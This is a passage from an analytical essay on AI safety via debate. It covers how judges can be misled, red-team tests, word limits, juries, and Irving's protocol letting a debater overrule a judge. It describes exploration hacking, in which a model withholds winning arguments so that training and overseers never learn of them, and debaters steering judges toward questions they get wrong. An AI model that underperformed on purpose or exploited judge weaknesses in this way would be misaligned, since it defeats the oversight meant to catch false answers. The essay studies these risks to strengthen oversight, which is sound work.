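This reasoning is sound for the liar but leaves out the honest opponent, who will also improve. In one early OpenAI debate, the liar won because the honest expert never noticed that the judge had misunderstood the question. A more perceptive opponent might have corrected the mistake in a sentence. Before concluding that a judge has a lasting weakness, researchers could show the winning false argument to the honest side and give it as much time and help as it wants to write a reply. If new judges still accept the false answer, the evidence of a lasting weakness is much stronger.

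Irving and Askell's "most powerful intervention" is to give up on answering some kinds of question. If judges do well on one subject and badly on another, developers can use debate only for the first and train their systems not to pretend to know about the second. This works only if judges still do well on the first subject against stronger debaters, which a test with weak attackers cannot establish.

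### Checking that an AI attacker is trying

All these tests give false reassurance if the attacker holds back. Buhl and colleagues worry about the same problem during training, where it is called exploration hacking. A model avoids certain strategies that would win, so training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Their safety case therefore needs evidence that rules this out, which they call "exploration guarantees".

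They list several early ideas, which a red team could adapt:

- Draw many arguments from a model the developers trust and pick the best. This gives a minimum for what the attacker should be able to achieve. The trusted model will often be the weaker of the two, so the minimum may be low.
- Train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, its opponent probably had few winning strategies left to find. But if the opponent is still holding back during the extra training, the result will look the same.
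- Train a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring.
- Examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has stopped improving because it failed to explore, or that some extra training data would change its reward by an unusual amount.
- Build models that hold back on purpose, and see which methods can detect them or make them try.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust exploration guarantees, and they strongly expect to need new methods that look inside the model. Getting these guarantees may be somewhat easier for a red team than for the safety case, because they are most useful when the reward is trustworthy. In debate training, the reward depends on the judge, whose reliability is in question. In a red-team test, the attacker tries to get the judge to accept an answer the experimenters know to be false, so they can tell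 whether it has succeeded.

Even with a perfect guarantee that the attacker did its best, a developer would still have to allow for stronger debaters.

### Limits on length and speed

Other proposals change the debate to give strong debaters less room to use their strength, most simply by limiting length. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, an AI lost its whole lead over elite human debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Word limits also stopped DeepMind's critic from winning by sheer length. Such limits also make today's tests more informative about future debaters if they keep those debaters close to the strength of today's attackers.

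Tight length limits can also hurt honest debaters, because correcting a lie can take more words than telling it. The DeepMind team acknowledge that their 150-word limit can keep the critic from explaining a point with enough nuance, even where a longer explanation would help the judge. In the OpenAI physics debates, a liar could exploit an ambiguous word, and the honest side could not reliably explain the trick in 250 characters.

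The right limit therefore depends on the subject, and developers would have to look for it by measuring the judge's accuracy at different limits. They would need to repeat these tests as debaters improve. A word limit doesn't stop a debater from searching through thousands of short arguments for the most misleading one. A speed limit is even less effective if the judge reads a finished transcript.

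### Making the judge's task simpler

A rule can also give the judge an easier question to decide. Michael and colleagues found that their judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, without being told to. They expect this habit to become more useful as debaters get stronger. One clear lie is enough to decide the debate, so the judge doesn't have to weigh the whole case, and a good opponent is more likely to find that lie. But a dishonest debater may convince the judge that the honest one has lied, which happened in some of their debates.

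*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide, as courts and debating competitions sometimes do. Some of its results fit this idea. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

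Neither comparison shows that a checklist would work. The experimenters asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected one side may have been more willing to call it biased. Only 30% of the judges identified the right side.

Developers could also select and train the judges. Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters. Superforecasters are amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals and improve with practice and teamwork. But developers would have to select superjudges using today's debates, and the people who are best at catching clumsy liars may not be the best at catching skilled ones.

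### Juries and shared mistakes

If one judge is unreliable, using several seems natural. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors' errors are independent. For example, if each juror has an 80% chance of being right on every question, the majority vote of 11 jurors is right about 99% of the time.

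Irving and Askell point out that the theorem also works in reverse, so majority voting makes weakly bad judgements worse. Suppose the jurors still average 80%, but are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth. A jury of 11 is then almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. But a liar who can choose the question can pick one from the second group, where her success rate rises from 80% with a single juror to 99% with the jury.

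Human judges make some errors individually and share others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously between judges who received their cases at random. Juries can reduce that kind of variation, but adding jurors doesn't remove a bias they all share. The review also lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed the same biases, including anchoring on an early number and being swayed by how a question is framed.

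The detective-story experiment gives a rough idea of the problem. Judges were right 63% of the time in the debates where the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time where that debater spoke second. If every judge had the same chance of being right within each group, a jury of 11 would raise the 63% to 82% and lower the 41% to 27%. Average accuracy would rise by only about two points. (The experiment used four stories and kept the same side first throughout each one, so the difference may come from the stories instead of the speaking order. For a jury, the effect would be the same.)

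Juries of language models show how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of adding judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth about two independent judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model's accuracy on one test was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing models from different families did not by itself make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear advantage for juries over the best single judge on any of seven sets of questions. People probably differ from one another more than these models do, but these results are a reason not to treat their votes as independent.

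A strong debater could also make human judges' errors less independent. If the debater is rewarded for winning a majority, training favours arguments that fool many people over those that fool one unusual person. A jury's record against weak attackers may therefore overstate how much it will help against stronger ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) among work on both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries.

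Developers can also repeat the whole debate. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer would use a research paper written by the AI only if it won all of several separate debates. A false paper with a 20% chance of winning each debate would win five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, but a true paper with a 90% chance would win all five only 59% of the time. Repetition gives no protection if the false paper contains an argument that judges accept every time.

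### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving's post for UK AISI also proposes rules for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The developer doesn't know which ones, but a debater may be able to work it out. The rules go like this:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
2. Bob chooses which questions he would not trust the judge to answer.
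3. These may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each occurs in some agreed distribution.
4. If the debate puts one of those questions to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
5. The judge's other answers stand, and Alice wins if they still support her statement.

Suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 3%, so Bob can overrule the judge on three of them. Alice claims that most of nine studies support a certain drug. The judge looks at each study and decides that seven do. Bob overrules three of those answers, which leaves four. Alice needs five, so she loses. If the judge had counted eight, five would have remained and she would have won.

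Bob needs this power because the judge may have misread three of the studies. If so, only four support the drug, Alice's claim is false, and Bob can correct the judge's errors. But if the judge was right about all seven, Bob can overrule three correct answers, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. The same rules apply in both cases because only the debaters can tell them apart. Developers would therefore have to read a loss for Alice as "not established", not as evidence that her claim is false.

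Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her claim has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions. An argument with ten steps that all have to hold is not robust, since Bob only needs to overrule one. If Bob could overrule three steps, Alice would need something like four separate arguments, each sufficient on its own.

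This approach addresses the attacker-strength gap differently from a better red team. The developer only needs to know how often the judge answers questions wrongly, provided the questions come from the right distribution, and no longer has to estimate how often a dishonest future debater could persuade the judge.

However, Bob has to be very capable, because he must know which of the judge's answers are wrong and choose his questions before the argument begins. A full list of these questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff. To check whether a question is on the list, someone asks Cliff, then resets him so that his earlier answers cannot influence the next one. Asking Cliff about random questions shows whether he rejects too many. This test takes little effort because it needs no human verdicts.

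Cliff would still have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considers building the list gradually during the debate, but doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument may rely on the same question. He also thinks, without much confidence, that something useful would still hold for debaters with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a protocol for such debaters. Irving's post leaves open whether his rules could be combined with such work.

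### Whether useful claims would survive

One difficulty readers of the post raised was how to verify ε. Replies suggested either checking the judge against expert teams or raising ε as far as possible while still allowing useful work.

Checking the judge against experts is practical if ε is not too small. If a team of experts agrees with the judge on all of 300 randomly chosen questions, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 1% of such questions. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions. But the experts may share the judge's mistakes, which this check would miss. Raising ε is the safer choice, since it lets Bob correct more answers, but the largest ε that the work can tolerate may still be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

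The other reader's objection is about what Alice could ever prove. Suppose the human judge is replaced by a device that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask the device bear on that program, so Bob can overrule every relevant one. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her claim without the device. The reader asked whether Bob gets to choose his questions after hearing the topic. In the version with Cliff, he does, because the debate starts with the topic and the copying comes next.

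The same thing could happen with people. Suppose 0.1% of the questions people are normally asked are relevant to a piece of AI research, and ε is 1%. Bob could then overrule every relevant answer, so Alice could never show that the research was sound.

Measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge would solve this, because most of those questions would be relevant and Bob could overrule only a few. But the developer would then have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong on questions picked by the debaters, who may have steered towards questions he gets wrong. That assumption again depends on how strong the debaters are. As a compromise, the developer could measure ε on questions from the relevant research field, which are common enough in the debate to limit Bob and which experimenters can sample without waiting for the debaters. This would work only if the debaters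 couldn't steer towards an unusual part of the field.

Irving's rules favour conclusions that a few changed answers would not overturn. A claim that eight of nine studies support a drug has some room for error, but a claim that a long proof is correct has none if every step depends on a judge's answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves a related theorem about debates that break a problem into smaller ones. The problems such debates can settle efficiently depend on how easily changes in the smaller answers would flip the result. The theorem is about efficiency and does not address Irving's rules.
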